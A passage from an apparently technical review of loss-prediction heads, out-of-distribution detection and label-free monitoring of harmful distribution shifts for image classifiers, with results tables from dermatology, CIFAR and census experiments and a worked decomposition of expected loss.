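The table gives the results in per cent, first without the head and then with it. Familiar lesions are the positive cases, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. The false-positive column uses the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar lesions. Detection error is the lowest error rate at any threshold. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of the cases a detector picks out are correct as it picks out more of them. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common the positive cases are.

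| OOD images | Number | False positives | Detection error | AUROC | AUPR, lesions positive | AUPR, OOD positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microscope images of bowel cancer | 1,350 | 51.41 / 17.93 | 21.44 / 10.19 | 87.27 / 96.43 | 91.41 / 97.73 | 81.71 / 94.43 |
| Lesions behind a black box | 2,025 | 36.43 / 5.16 | 17.84 / 4.91 | 90.74 / 98.74 | 90.91 / 98.71 | 91.15 / 98.71 |
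| Lesion images with about 70% masked | 2,454 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 100 / 100 | 99.97 / 99.97 | 99.98 / 99.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 3,000 | 71.05 / 47.35 | 28.7 / 20.92 | 79.03 / 87.57 | 81.68 / 87.74 | 76.38 / 86.84 |
| Clinical photographs of healthy skin | 723 | 65.56 / 35.13 | 25.0 / 14.11 | 82.58 / 92.15 | 93.37 / 96.71 | 61.07 / 79.09 |
| Skin patches cut from ISIC images | 1,565 | 56.04 / 21.6 | 21.6 / 10.38 | 87.14 / 95.69 | 91.22 / 97.2 | 82.59 / 92.14 |

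The version trained with a head did better on every set that left room for improvement. The bowel-cancer row is the least reliable, because Narayanaswamy and colleagues chose T and η on those images for both versions. The other five rows reused those settings without further tuning, and four still show large gains. Even so, the better version accepted 47.35% of the 3,000 ImageNet photographs, which show everyday things, as familiar skin lesions.

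These results show that joint training produced a classifier whose own confidence better separated familiar from unfamiliar images. They don't measure how well the error head works as a detector. ODIN uses only the classifier's raw scores and their gradient, so deleting the head after training would not change the results.

The same applies to the study's last experiment, on the three diagnoses left out of training: benign keratosis, vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinoma. The AUROC for distinguishing them from the five diagnoses used in training rose from 56.3% to 65.26%. This test is the hardest and the closest to the clinical problem, since squamous cell carcinoma is a cancer and a five-class system has no label for it. An AUROC of 65% means that if you pair an image of a left-out diagnosis with an image of a trained one, the detector ranks the two in the wrong order about one time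 in three.

### Removing the head

A test on CIFAR-100 suggests the opposite. In *Task-Aware Variational Adversarial Active Learning*, Kim, Park and colleagues combined a ranking head with a second network that identifies images unlike those already labelled. In Yoo and Kweon's experiments, only the classifier in the error-head condition had an error head attached, so a difference in accuracy could come from better-chosen images or from the head's effect on training.

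To separate the two, Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers, without a head, on the images each method had selected. Without the head, accuracy in the last round of labelling was 0.51% higher for their own method, at 68.83%, and 0.36% higher for Yoo and Kweon's. Differences this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the head helped as it did in dermatology.

Several things might explain the disagreement. The dermatology classifier started from ImageNet features and was trained on very uneven classes, while CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in each class. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the head may also have stopped influencing the classifier early, since Kim and colleagues report in their supplement that they stopped passing the head's gradient back after pass 120 of 200. The algorithm in their main paper instead freezes the head's own weights for the last 20% of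 training but keeps the head's loss in the classifier's objective. In the dermatology study, λ multiplied a sum over pairs, which may have given the head much more weight. Since nobody varied these factors one at a time, the 4.8-point gain is best treated as a result about one dataset and one training recipe.

### Blocking the head's gradient

*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* reports that when a squared-error head and a classifier trained together on ImageNet, their gradients conflicted and the features they shared deteriorated. The experiments used Vision Transformers, image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. An earlier implementation had dealt with the problem by stopping training early, at around the twelfth pass through the data in the example shown.

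The remedy is to place a stop-gradient between the features and the head. The head still receives the features as input, but its loss updates only its own weights, so the classifier learns exactly as it would without the head.

The paper measures the effect on the features by Recall@1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to the same class. On three image collections the network had not trained on (birds, cars and products), Recall@1 was 0.065 (±0.012) higher than in the joint version. The head's AUROC for predicting nearest-neighbour mistakes rose by 0.021 (±0.030), which is within the noise. So blocking the gradient protected the features without measurably hurting the head, though the comparison doesn't isolate the stop-gradient, because the new version also kept the pretrained network frozen and replaced squared error with a ranking loss.

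Freezing the classifier also shortens training. Its features for a given image no longer change, so the program can compute them once, store them and train the head on the stored features. For a large Vision Transformer, this took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 18 days for the standard joint method.

In his thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, Michael Kirchhof, the paper's first author, also tested PCGrad, a milder method that keeps both gradients but removes the part of each that conflicts with the other. The stop-gradient performed better than PCGrad, and it improved both the classifier and the uncertainty estimates compared with unrestricted joint training. This is more direct evidence for keeping the error head's gradients out of the classifier, although it comes from the same line of work.

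Protecting the classifier does not guarantee that the head will detect unfamiliar data. The head in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* gave almost the same range of outputs for images from the dataset it was trained on as for images from datasets it had never seen, with an AUROC of 0.503 for separating the two. Kirchhof and his co-authors welcomed this because they wanted a head that measures how ambiguous an image is and works on any dataset. The same result would be a failure for DEP, which is meant to detect unfamiliar data.

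### ConfidNet

ConfidNet, the method of Corbière and colleagues, begins with a finished classifier. Its purpose is to recognise the classifier's mistakes, with no attempt to make the classifier more accurate. The head's target is the true class probability (TCP), the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This is the cross-entropy loss in another form:

TCP = e^(−loss)

The lesion from the earlier example has a TCP of 0.936 if it is a nevus and 0.047 if it is a melanoma. A high TCP means a low loss, so ranking labelled images by TCP gives the reverse of ranking them by loss.

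TCP can also show whether an answer is right. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the answer is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a probability above 1/K, so the answer is wrong. Between these limits, the answer could be right or wrong. Softmax confidence does not show this, because it is the probability of the top class, whether or not that class is correct.

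Unlike the loss, TCP always lies between 0 and 1, which suits a head trained with squared error. If the classifier gives the true class 1% on one image and 0.01% on another, the losses are 4.6 and 9.2, but both TCPs are close to zero. A few very confident mistakes therefore can't dominate the head's training. However, a predicted TCP can't be converted back into an expected loss. The ambiguous lesion has an average TCP of 0.67 and a pointwise risk of 0.97, but e^(−0.97) is 0.38.

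Training has three stages:

1. The classifier learns its task alone, and its weights are then fixed.
2. A head with five layers learns to predict TCP from the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer.
3. The program copies the layers that compute those features and adjusts the copy together with the head, at a lower learning rate and with dropout switched off.

The third stage gives the head its own features while leaving the original classifier's answers unchanged. It raised the AUPR for finding mistakes from 72.68% to 73.68% on CIFAR-100 and from 43.94% to 45.89% on MNIST's handwritten digits. Softmax confidence scored 35.05% on MNIST, so most of ConfidNet's advantage there came before this stage. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the method, also keeps the classifier fixed. It also uses predicted TCP to choose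 which of a model's own answers on unlabelled images are reliable enough for further training.

*Joint Training for Selective Prediction* (2024) describes a compromise for systems that can pass difficult cases to a person. The classifier trains together with a deferral part, which decides when to pass a case on, but the deferral part also has its own encoder (the layers that turn an input into features). The deferral part's final layer uses features from both encoders.

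### Training losses or held-out losses?

Corbière and colleagues also tested whether a head does better when trained on held-out errors. They set aside 10% of the images and trained ConfidNet on those instead of the training images. The table shows the AUPR for finding mistakes, with softmax confidence for comparison. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

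| Data and classifier | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70% | 57.34% | 33.41% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05% | 43.94% | 34.22% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.18% | 50.72% | 47.96% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36% | 49.94% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99% | 73.68% | 73.85% |
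| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53% | 50.28% | 50.15% |

Heads trained on held-out errors did worse in five of the six cases. On the three digit classifiers, they did worse even than softmax confidence, which needs no head.

The number of mistakes explains much of this. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both training and held-out digits. With 6,000 of the 60,000 digits held out, the head would have fewer than 180 mistakes to learn from, while the other 54,000 could supply up to 1,620. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies quoted at the start of this section imply about 1,700 mistakes among 5,000 held-out images and about 2,000 among 45,000 training images. The two sources are then nearly equal in mistakes, and the results are nearly equal as well. (The CIFAR-100 comparison is not quite even, because the figure for training images includes the third stage of training, while the one for the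 small MNIST network does not.)

A graded target also helps because mistakes are scarce. The true class probability (TCP) carries information about every image, including how close the classifier came to a mistake on the images it got right. When Corbière and colleagues trained the head on CIFAR-10 to predict only whether an answer was right or wrong, instead of predicting TCP, the AUPR fell from 49.94% to 47.95%.

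*Calibration in One Go* (2026) made a related comparison for calibrators, small functions that correct a classifier's probabilities. It compared calibrators fitted on a validation set after training with versions that had the same number of parameters but were trained with the classifier on the training set. The jointly trained versions generally did as well or better. One exception was matrix scaling, which recomputes each class's score from all the scores. On CIFAR-10, it did better when fitted afterwards on validation data. On CIFAR-100, however, fitting it afterwards failed to converge, while the joint version trained without trouble. A matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 weights, which is a lot to fit on a small validation set.

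These experiments weaken the case for training the head on held-out errors, but only for images like those in training. Lahlou and colleagues object that loss-prediction modules such as Yoo and Kweon's capture only the error on training data, and so will generally underestimate uncertainty on new data. This can happen even when a head ranks images well, as Li and colleagues' head did, ranking CIFAR-10 test images almost perfectly after learning from training losses. If a classifier's losses are all much lower on its training images, a head can learn which images are harder and still predict too low a loss for every new image.

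### DEUP

In its simplest form, DEUP takes a trained classifier and a labelled validation set and computes the classifier's loss on each validation image. A separate error predictor e(x) then learns those losses with squared error. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

u(x) = e(x) − a(x),

where a(x) is an estimate of the label noise at x. If no such estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and treat the whole predicted loss as a cautious substitute. They did this in their image experiments, so those results test predicted error without any subtraction.

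Active learning makes the method harder to apply because the classifier keeps changing. Suppose the classifier mistakes a melanoma for a nevus, with a loss of 3.06. An expert then labels the image, the classifier trains on it, and the loss falls to 0.1. The error predictor now has two very different targets for the image, even though the image hasn't changed.

DEUP addresses this by also giving the error predictor information about the training set. A density estimate indicates how common similar inputs are in the training data, and a variance estimate indicates how much the predictions of different plausible models vary. A third input records whether the image was in the training set. Once the melanoma and others like it are in the training data, density goes up and variance goes down, so a lower target is consistent with the new inputs. The predictor learns a relation between these quantities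 and the loss, which can still hold after the classifier changes.

Active learning also supplies out-of-sample errors without extra labelling, because the program can record the classifier's loss on each newly labelled image before training on it. Before any new labels arrive, it can divide the existing labelled data into parts, train temporary classifiers on some of them and measure their losses on the rest.

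Lahlou and colleagues used this second approach for CIFAR-10. They trained five temporary classifiers, each on eight of the ten classes, treated the two missing classes as unfamiliar images, and trained the error predictor on the resulting losses. They then trained the final classifier on all ten classes and tested the predictor on house numbers from SVHN. Ordinary cross-entropy requires a correct class, and a house number has none among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. They therefore used a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the correct answer for a house number is "no" to all ten.

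The table compares DEUP with four other methods. MC-Dropout runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off, and a deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks. DUQ and DUE are single networks designed to be less certain about inputs far from the training data. The rank correlation compares predicted uncertainty with actual loss, and AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

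| Method | Rank correlation, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC-Dropout | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | not given | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the losses best but only tied with the ensemble at detecting house numbers. Its estimates also correlated better with the real error than those of the other methods on every type of corruption tested in CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and other distortions. The classifier kept an accuracy of 93.89%. Training everything took about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks, far more than adding a small head would. Unlike the other methods, DEUP had also been trained for this kind of task, because its predictor learned from errors on missing classes.

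Lahlou and colleagues tried a mixed design on a regression task, predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. One network had an output for the prediction and another for its expected error. They trained both outputs on half of the training data, then only the error output on the other half, so it was also trained on errors for drug pairs that the prediction output had not been fitted to. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the real errors, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble. The estimates were still too low, and intervals meant to contain 68% of the true values contained 36%, compared with 11% for the ensemble.

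The image experiments also tested which inputs the error predictor needs. With density, variance and the training-set indicator, the rank correlation on house numbers was 0.426, and without the indicator it was 0.419. With the image alone, it fell to 0.352, below the 0.378 that DUE's variance achieved without an error predictor. Adding the image to density and variance reduced the correlation from 0.419 to 0.382. The version of DEUP in the table therefore does not use the image as a direct input. A DEP head has the classifier's features for an image but no estimate of density or variance, so DEUP's results on unfamiliar data are weak evidence for DEP.

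## Can predicted error reveal a distribution shift?

During training, an error head learns which feature patterns occur with high losses. If a larger share of incoming images has those patterns, the average predicted loss rises. An alarm based on this average should therefore go off when a shift lowers the classifier's accuracy, but not when the shift is harmless.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

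Many shift detectors respond to any change in the data. Black box shift detection (BBSD), for example, compares a classifier's softmax outputs on old and new images using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) note in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that BBSD can identify shifts such as crops and rotations from about 200 images. But it would probably also respond to the rise in the share of nevi from 67% to 99% described earlier. An alarm that responds only to a rise in predicted loss should not go off in that case, as long as the classifier recognises nevi well.

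Ginsberg and colleagues call a covariate shift harmful if it may weaken the classifier's ability to generalise. They point out that a classifier often works on a wider range of inputs than its training data because engineers build in tolerance for certain changes. For example, a convolutional network can recognise a pattern in different parts of an image. If a new photographer places lesions slightly off-centre, the input distribution shifts, but the network may stay just as accurate.

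Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, argue that predicting a classifier's mistakes can be easier than correcting them, because it may only require recognising the groups on which the classifier does badly. Their example is a network trained on photographs of celebrities that performs poorly on men with blond hair. An error estimator only has to learn that blond men are often misclassified, and its average predicted error will rise if their share of the data rises.

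This argument applies to shifts towards inputs that were already difficult. It gives much less reason to expect a high predicted error for an input unlike anything in the training data.

### The PRoFILE experiments

The claim that an error head detects shifts rests on two experiments in the PRoFILE paper. In one, Thiagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and its head on CIFAR-10 and ran them on the distorted images of CIFAR-10-C. For each of five types of corruption, the average predicted loss over 500 images rose steadily as the corruption grew more severe.

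In the other, they trained a small convolutional network and its head on MNIST and ran them on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The USPS eights with the lowest predicted losses look typical, while those with the highest have unusual shapes that do not occur in MNIST.

A useful head should produce the CIFAR-10-C result, but the experiment is a weak test. Heavy corruption usually lowers a classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy, so average softmax confidence might have shown the same trend without a head, and the paper doesn't compare the two. It also doesn't report an AUROC or false-alarm rate for detecting the shift, or specify whether the head was trained with the ranking loss or with dropout calibration.

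The digit experiment compares USPS eights only with one another, so it suggests that the head can pick out odd examples within a new dataset, but not that it would detect the change from MNIST. The large OOD gains in the dermatology study don't show this either, because those scores came from ODIN and not from the head.

### From a score to an alarm

Detecting a shift from the predicted loss requires a reference, a window of recent images and a threshold. In an invented example, a clinic gets its reference by running the loss-prediction head on held-out images from the original distribution, and the predicted losses have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The reference images should be held out because the head may predict lower losses for images it trained on, and ordinary new images would then look like a shift.

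The clinic then averages the predicted loss over each window of 500 new images. If nothing has changed, these averages vary around 0.30 with a standard error of 0.60/√500, or about 0.027. An alarm set three standard errors above the mean goes off at about 0.38. By chance alone, about 0.13% of windows would exceed that level.

Window size determines how small a shift the alarm can detect and how long detection takes. The table assumes that the standard deviation stays at 0.60 and that the averages are normally distributed, which is only roughly true for windows of 50.

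| Images per window | Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm if the mean rises to 0.35 | Chance of an alarm if the mean rises to 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.55 | 1% | 11% |
| 500 | 0.38 | 13% | 99.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 99.8% | almost 100% |

If the clinic takes 50 photographs a day, a window of 500 fills in 10 days and a window of 5,000 in 100. The shorter window is clearly better for detecting the large shift. It would need about eight windows on average, or 80 days, to detect the small one, but it could take much longer.

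Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 0.13% chance of a false alarm, a hospital network that fills one window every day has about a 39% chance of at least one in a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the network could divide it equally among the 365 tests, which raises the threshold to about 3.6 standard errors, or 0.40. This correction requires choosing the number of tests in advance.

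### Why ranks suit a ranking head

The average score is a questionable summary for a head trained with the ranking loss, because stretching only the high scores would affect the alarm and the loss does little to prevent that. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by ten, would not affect the alarm, because the reference scores would change in the same way.

Suppose 2% of the images in a window are of a new and difficult kind, and the head gives each a score of 5. If the other images still average 0.30, the window's mean is 0.394 and the alarm goes off. A second head might rank all the images in the same order but give the difficult ones a score of 1.5, in which case the mean is 0.324 and the alarm doesn't go off.

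A rank-based test gives both heads the same result. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, estimates the probability that a random image from the window scores above a random reference image, which is the AUROC for separating the two sets. Without a shift, this probability is 50%. With 500 images in the window and 5,000 reference images, three standard errors above 50% is about 54%.

In the example, however, the AUROC is only about 51%, so the rank test misses the shift with either head. The test is better at detecting a modest change in most images than a large change in a few. A compromise is to count the images that score above a fixed high threshold. This count depends only on the order of the scores but focuses on the images most likely to be misclassified.

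### Monitoring a stream without labels

Amoukou and colleagues built a monitor around such a count. They started from a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that requires the true label of each new input. That method tracks the classifier's average loss since deployment and raises an alarm when the average demonstrably exceeds the loss on the original data by more than a set tolerance.

The method uses a confidence sequence so that the data can be checked continuously. This is a series of intervals, one for each moment, wide enough that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. A hospital can therefore check after every image without further correction, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a single look at the data. The wider intervals make detection slower.

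Without labels, the monitor needs a substitute for the loss. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate error estimator on labelled data, then used more labelled data to choose two thresholds, one separating high real losses from low ones and one doing the same for estimated losses. They searched for the pair that caught the most high-loss inputs while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

An invented example shows how the number of flagged inputs can trigger an alarm. On the original data, 10% of inputs have a high loss. The estimator flags 8% of inputs: 6.5% have a high loss and 1.5% don't. After deployment, it flags 11%. If false flags still make up no more than 1.5% of all inputs, at least 9.5% of all inputs must have a high loss.

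The stricter version of the test compares this 9.5% with the original 10% and raises no alarm. The more sensitive version compares it with the 6.5% that the estimator detected on the original data, so it can raise an alarm. Both versions allow for sampling error. The main results come from the sensitive version, which detected far more shifts.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags do not become more common, and checking this requires labels. A harmless shift could break the assumption. For example, a new camera might produce features that the estimator associates with errors, even though the classifier still answers correctly. In the experiments, the assumption held only about half the time, but when it failed, the rate of false flags often rose by less than one percentage point.

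The largest test on natural shifts used US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on data from other states and years. The table compares their monitor, which counts flagged inputs, with a simpler one that averages the estimated loss. Each shift began at observation 3,300.

| Monitor | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false | Average observation at detection |
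| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count of flagged inputs | 48% | 1.9% | 3,727 |
| Average estimated loss | 1% | 19% | 4,945 |

The count took about 427 observations after the shift to detect it, and it missed slightly more than half of the harmful shifts, partly because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If the share of high-loss inputs doubles from 10% to 20% at observation 3,300, the average since deployment is only 11.1% at observation 3,727. A longer period before the shift would dilute the increase even more.

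On four other tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the count detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The average detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. The estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in real error. So an estimator can be useful for monitoring even when its individual predictions are inaccurate, as long as the monitor uses them only to separate high losses from low ones.

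These results support predicted error as a signal of harmful shifts, but they don't directly test DEP. For the tabular data, the error estimators were random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on labelled examples that the classifier hadn't trained on. For the celebrity photographs, the estimator was a second full ResNet-50. A DEP head learns from training losses and shares the classifier's features, so it might detect harmful shifts better or worse than these estimators.

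### Monitoring without a separate estimator

Later monitors suggest that the separate estimator may not be necessary. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, replaced it with one minus the softmax confidence. Their monitor is for classifiers that keep adjusting their weights on unlabelled data after deployment. Such updates can help a classifier handle a shift, but they can also degrade it until it gives every image the same label.

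They also relaxed the assumption about false flags. In the example above, false flags could rise from 1.5% to 4% of inputs without invalidating the estimate if the monitor also missed high-loss inputs making up at least 2.5% of inputs, because the misses would offset the extra false flags in the count. As the classifier changes, the monitor recalculates its threshold on 1,000 labelled images from the original distribution.

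The chance of a false alarm over the whole stream was at most 20%, as long as the assumption held. Under the most severe noise in ImageNet-C, a distorted version of ImageNet, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on undistorted ImageNet images or on satellite images whose error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused by setting the learning rate too high.

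How the monitor used softmax confidence mattered, because averaging one minus the confidence and treating that as the error detected the harmful shift in only one of four cases. Schirmer and colleagues also ran the earlier monitor by Amoukou and colleagues. It was only slightly slower than theirs when both tracked squared error in the probabilities, but far too conservative when both tracked the share of wrong answers. Schirmer and colleagues' own assumption also failed for a classifier that did not adapt under the most severe noise.

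Confidence was a poor signal for methods that adapt only the classifier's last layer, because those methods initially gave all images similar confidence. The distance between an image's features and the nearest class prototype was a better signal for these methods.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption that the classifier's accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. It labels the classifier suitable only if the evidence contradicts that assumption, and otherwise gives the result "inconclusive". The other monitors assume that the classifier is working until there is enough evidence against it, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that there is too little data.

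The filter uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to turn signals such as softmax confidence and entropy into a probability that each answer is correct. Pouget and colleagues fit it on held-out labelled data and found that more flexible models gave no consistent improvement. They then compare the average probability on a batch of new data with the average on a test set. On satellite images, they report that the filter identified accuracy drops of more than 3% without a mistake. They warn that the probabilities may not stay calibrated after a shift, so they adjust the acceptable margin.

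### Adding a few labels

A few true labels remove the need for that kind of assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the new data, then corrects the resulting estimate with the few inputs that have true labels.

Suppose the error rate on the unlabelled images is 12% when measured against the other model's labels. On a small labelled sample, the error rate is 14% when measured against that model's labels, but 20% against the true labels. The other model's labels therefore understate the error by six percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 18%. A single estimate can be far off when there are few true labels, but the estimates are right on average even if the other model is poor. If that model is more accurate, the estimates vary less, which leads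 to earlier alarms.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. Each step had one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true error passed the acceptable limit at step 600.

| Monitor | First alarm |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | about step 760 |
| Labelled images only | about step 800 |
| Unlabelled images only (Schirmer and colleagues) | none during the experiment |

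The unlabelled images saved about 40 steps, a modest gain given that there were 15 times as many of them. The comparison also puts the monitor without labels at a disadvantage, because Schirmer and colleagues designed it for classifiers that adapt, and this one was fixed. The noise was also milder than in their fastest detections. Still, the comparison shows that a method that reacts quickly to severe damage can miss a gradual decline altogether.

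Zhang and colleagues also measured false alarms on a language model answering questions. Among repeated runs without a harmful shift, the share with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout. The same correction should work if an error head supplies the estimates for unlabelled images, provided the head's outputs are first converted to the scale of the loss, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

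### Training models to disagree

Disagreement between models can also reveal harmful shifts. Models that fit the same training data should agree on an input when those data determine its answer. Disagreement therefore suggests that the data don't determine the answer, which makes the classifier's own answer less trustworthy.

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka used this idea in 2020 to estimate a classifier's error on new data. They compared the classifier with check models, whose features are meant to be similar for the training data and the new data. Their error estimate is the largest disagreement between the classifier and any check model. The estimate is reliable only if at least one check model is accurate on the new data.

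Detectron, Ginsberg and colleagues' method, searches for disagreement more directly. It trains new classifiers to match the correct labels on the training data while disagreeing with the original classifier on a batch of unlabelled inputs. For example, if the original classifier labels a lesion a nevus, the new one learns to spread its probability evenly over all the other diagnoses.

Agreement on the training data takes priority over disagreement on the new batch. In a batch of 20 images, each disagreement counts for 1/21 as much as one correct training label, so 20 disagreements cannot make up for one extra mistake on the training data. Detectron then trains further classifiers to disagree with the original on the images where the earlier ones still agreed with it. If the new classifiers disagree with the original much more than they would on a batch of familiar data, Detectron reports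 a harmful shift.

Detectron needs no held-out errors, but it needs the original training data and enough computing power to train new models for every batch. An error head needs only one pass per image. It responds to inputs like those the classifier got wrong, while Detectron responds to inputs that a model could label differently and still fit the training data.

A classifier can be right even when another classifier could disagree with it on the new data. Amoukou and colleagues describe a classifier with a perfect decision boundary and new data that move into an area without training examples. The classifier still gets every answer right, but another boundary that fits the training data equally well can classify the new data differently, so Detectron may raise a false alarm.

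They also compared the two methods on health survey data. In the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own monitor detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised alarms on 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 observations taken before any shift had begun. That rate is surprisingly high for a statistical test meant to limit false positives, so the way they applied Detectron may partly explain it.

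*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that removes the need for retraining and stored training data. D3M gives the classifier a last layer that outputs a range of plausible class scores instead of a single set. It draws many sets of predictions from that range and finds the one that disagrees most with the classifier's usual answers. It raises an alarm if this disagreement exceeds a level that only 10% of familiar batches reach.

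The table gives the percentage of harmful shifts detected from batches of 10, 20 and 50 examples. The lymph-node slides came from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Method | Lymph-node slides | CIFAR-10.1 | Heart disease records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBSD | 16 / 38 / 87 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Deep ensemble | 14 / 26 / 82 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
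| Detectron | 97 / 100 / 96 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| D3M | 89 / 93 / 99 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 38 / 25 / 69 |

Since each test has a false-alarm level of 10%, BBSD's results on CIFAR-10.1 are no better than chance. Detectron and D3M are far more sensitive, especially on the slides, where ten images are usually enough to detect the shift. An average of predicted losses would have difficulty detecting a shift with so few images. With the invented numbers used earlier, a window of ten images and a 10% false-alarm level would put the threshold at roughly 0.54, so the mean would have to rise by 80% for an alarm to be as likely as not.

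D3M's results are noisy. On the heart disease records, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 to 33 percentage points across runs. It handled a harmless shift better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then monitored it on later records. The model's performance barely changed over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, performance clearly fell, and D3M and all the comparison methods detected the shift.

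## What does a predicted error say about confidence in one answer?

A monitor averages scores over hundreds of images, so it can work even when individual scores are poor. A doctor deciding whether to trust the classifier on one lesion has only one score. If the error head outputs 1.8, that could mean that this answer is riskier than most, that its expected loss is 1.8, or that the classifier has learned little about lesions of this kind. Papers on error prediction often don't distinguish between these interpretations, but a score can be accurate under one and wrong under the others.

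### The parts of an expected loss

Take a classifier with only two classes, nevus and melanoma, and a lesion with an ambiguous appearance. Of all lesions that look exactly like it, 70% are nevi and 30% are melanomas. The classifier gives nevus 90% and melanoma 10%. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.1054, if the lesion is a nevus and −ln 0.1, or 2.3026, if it is a melanoma. The expected loss is therefore

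0.7 × 0.1054 + 0.3 × 2.3026 ≈ 0.765.

For cross-entropy, Lahlou and colleagues split this number into two parts. If μ stands for the true label probabilities and f for the classifier's, then

expected loss = H(μ) + KL(μ, f),

where H is the entropy and KL the KL divergence. Here H(μ) is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611. That is the aleatoric part, which even an ideal classifier would have. A different input, such as a second photograph or the patient's age, might reduce it.

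The KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or 0.154. Lahlou and colleagues attribute this epistemic part to two causes. Approximation uncertainty comes from limited data and computing power, and more examples of such lesions would reduce it. Model uncertainty arises when even the best function the network can represent differs from the ideal one, and reducing it requires a different model.

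The classifier's own estimate of its loss is the entropy of its output, 0.9 × 0.1054 + 0.1 × 2.3026 = 0.325, which is less than half the real loss. It is even lower than the loss from label noise alone, because the classifier gives 90% probability to one label for an ambiguous lesion.

### Why a high predicted error does not mean an unfamiliar input

About 80% of the expected loss in the example comes from label noise. A head that correctly predicted a loss of 0.765 would not show how much of it came from noise. The table compares the lesion with three others.

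| Lesion | True share of nevi | Classifier's probability for nevus | Expected loss | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ambiguous lesion | 70% | 90% | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| A common type that is a melanoma half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A rare type, absent from training, that is always a melanoma | 0% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| An ordinary mole photographed with an unfamiliar camera | 100% | 95% | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 |

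A perfect error head would give the common type and the rare type the same score, although the loss on the common type is unavoidable and the loss on the rare type could be reduced with more training data. It would give the mole from the unfamiliar camera a very low score, even though that image is out of distribution. These scores are appropriate if the doctor wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. They can mislead a doctor who wants to know whether the classifier has seen anything similar before, because a familiar image can get a high score and an unfamiliar one can get a low score.

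Subtracting an estimate of label noise, as DEUP does, would separate the common type from the rare one. But the epistemic error that remains doesn't measure unfamiliarity either, because a network too simple for its task can be wrong about lesions it has seen thousands of times.

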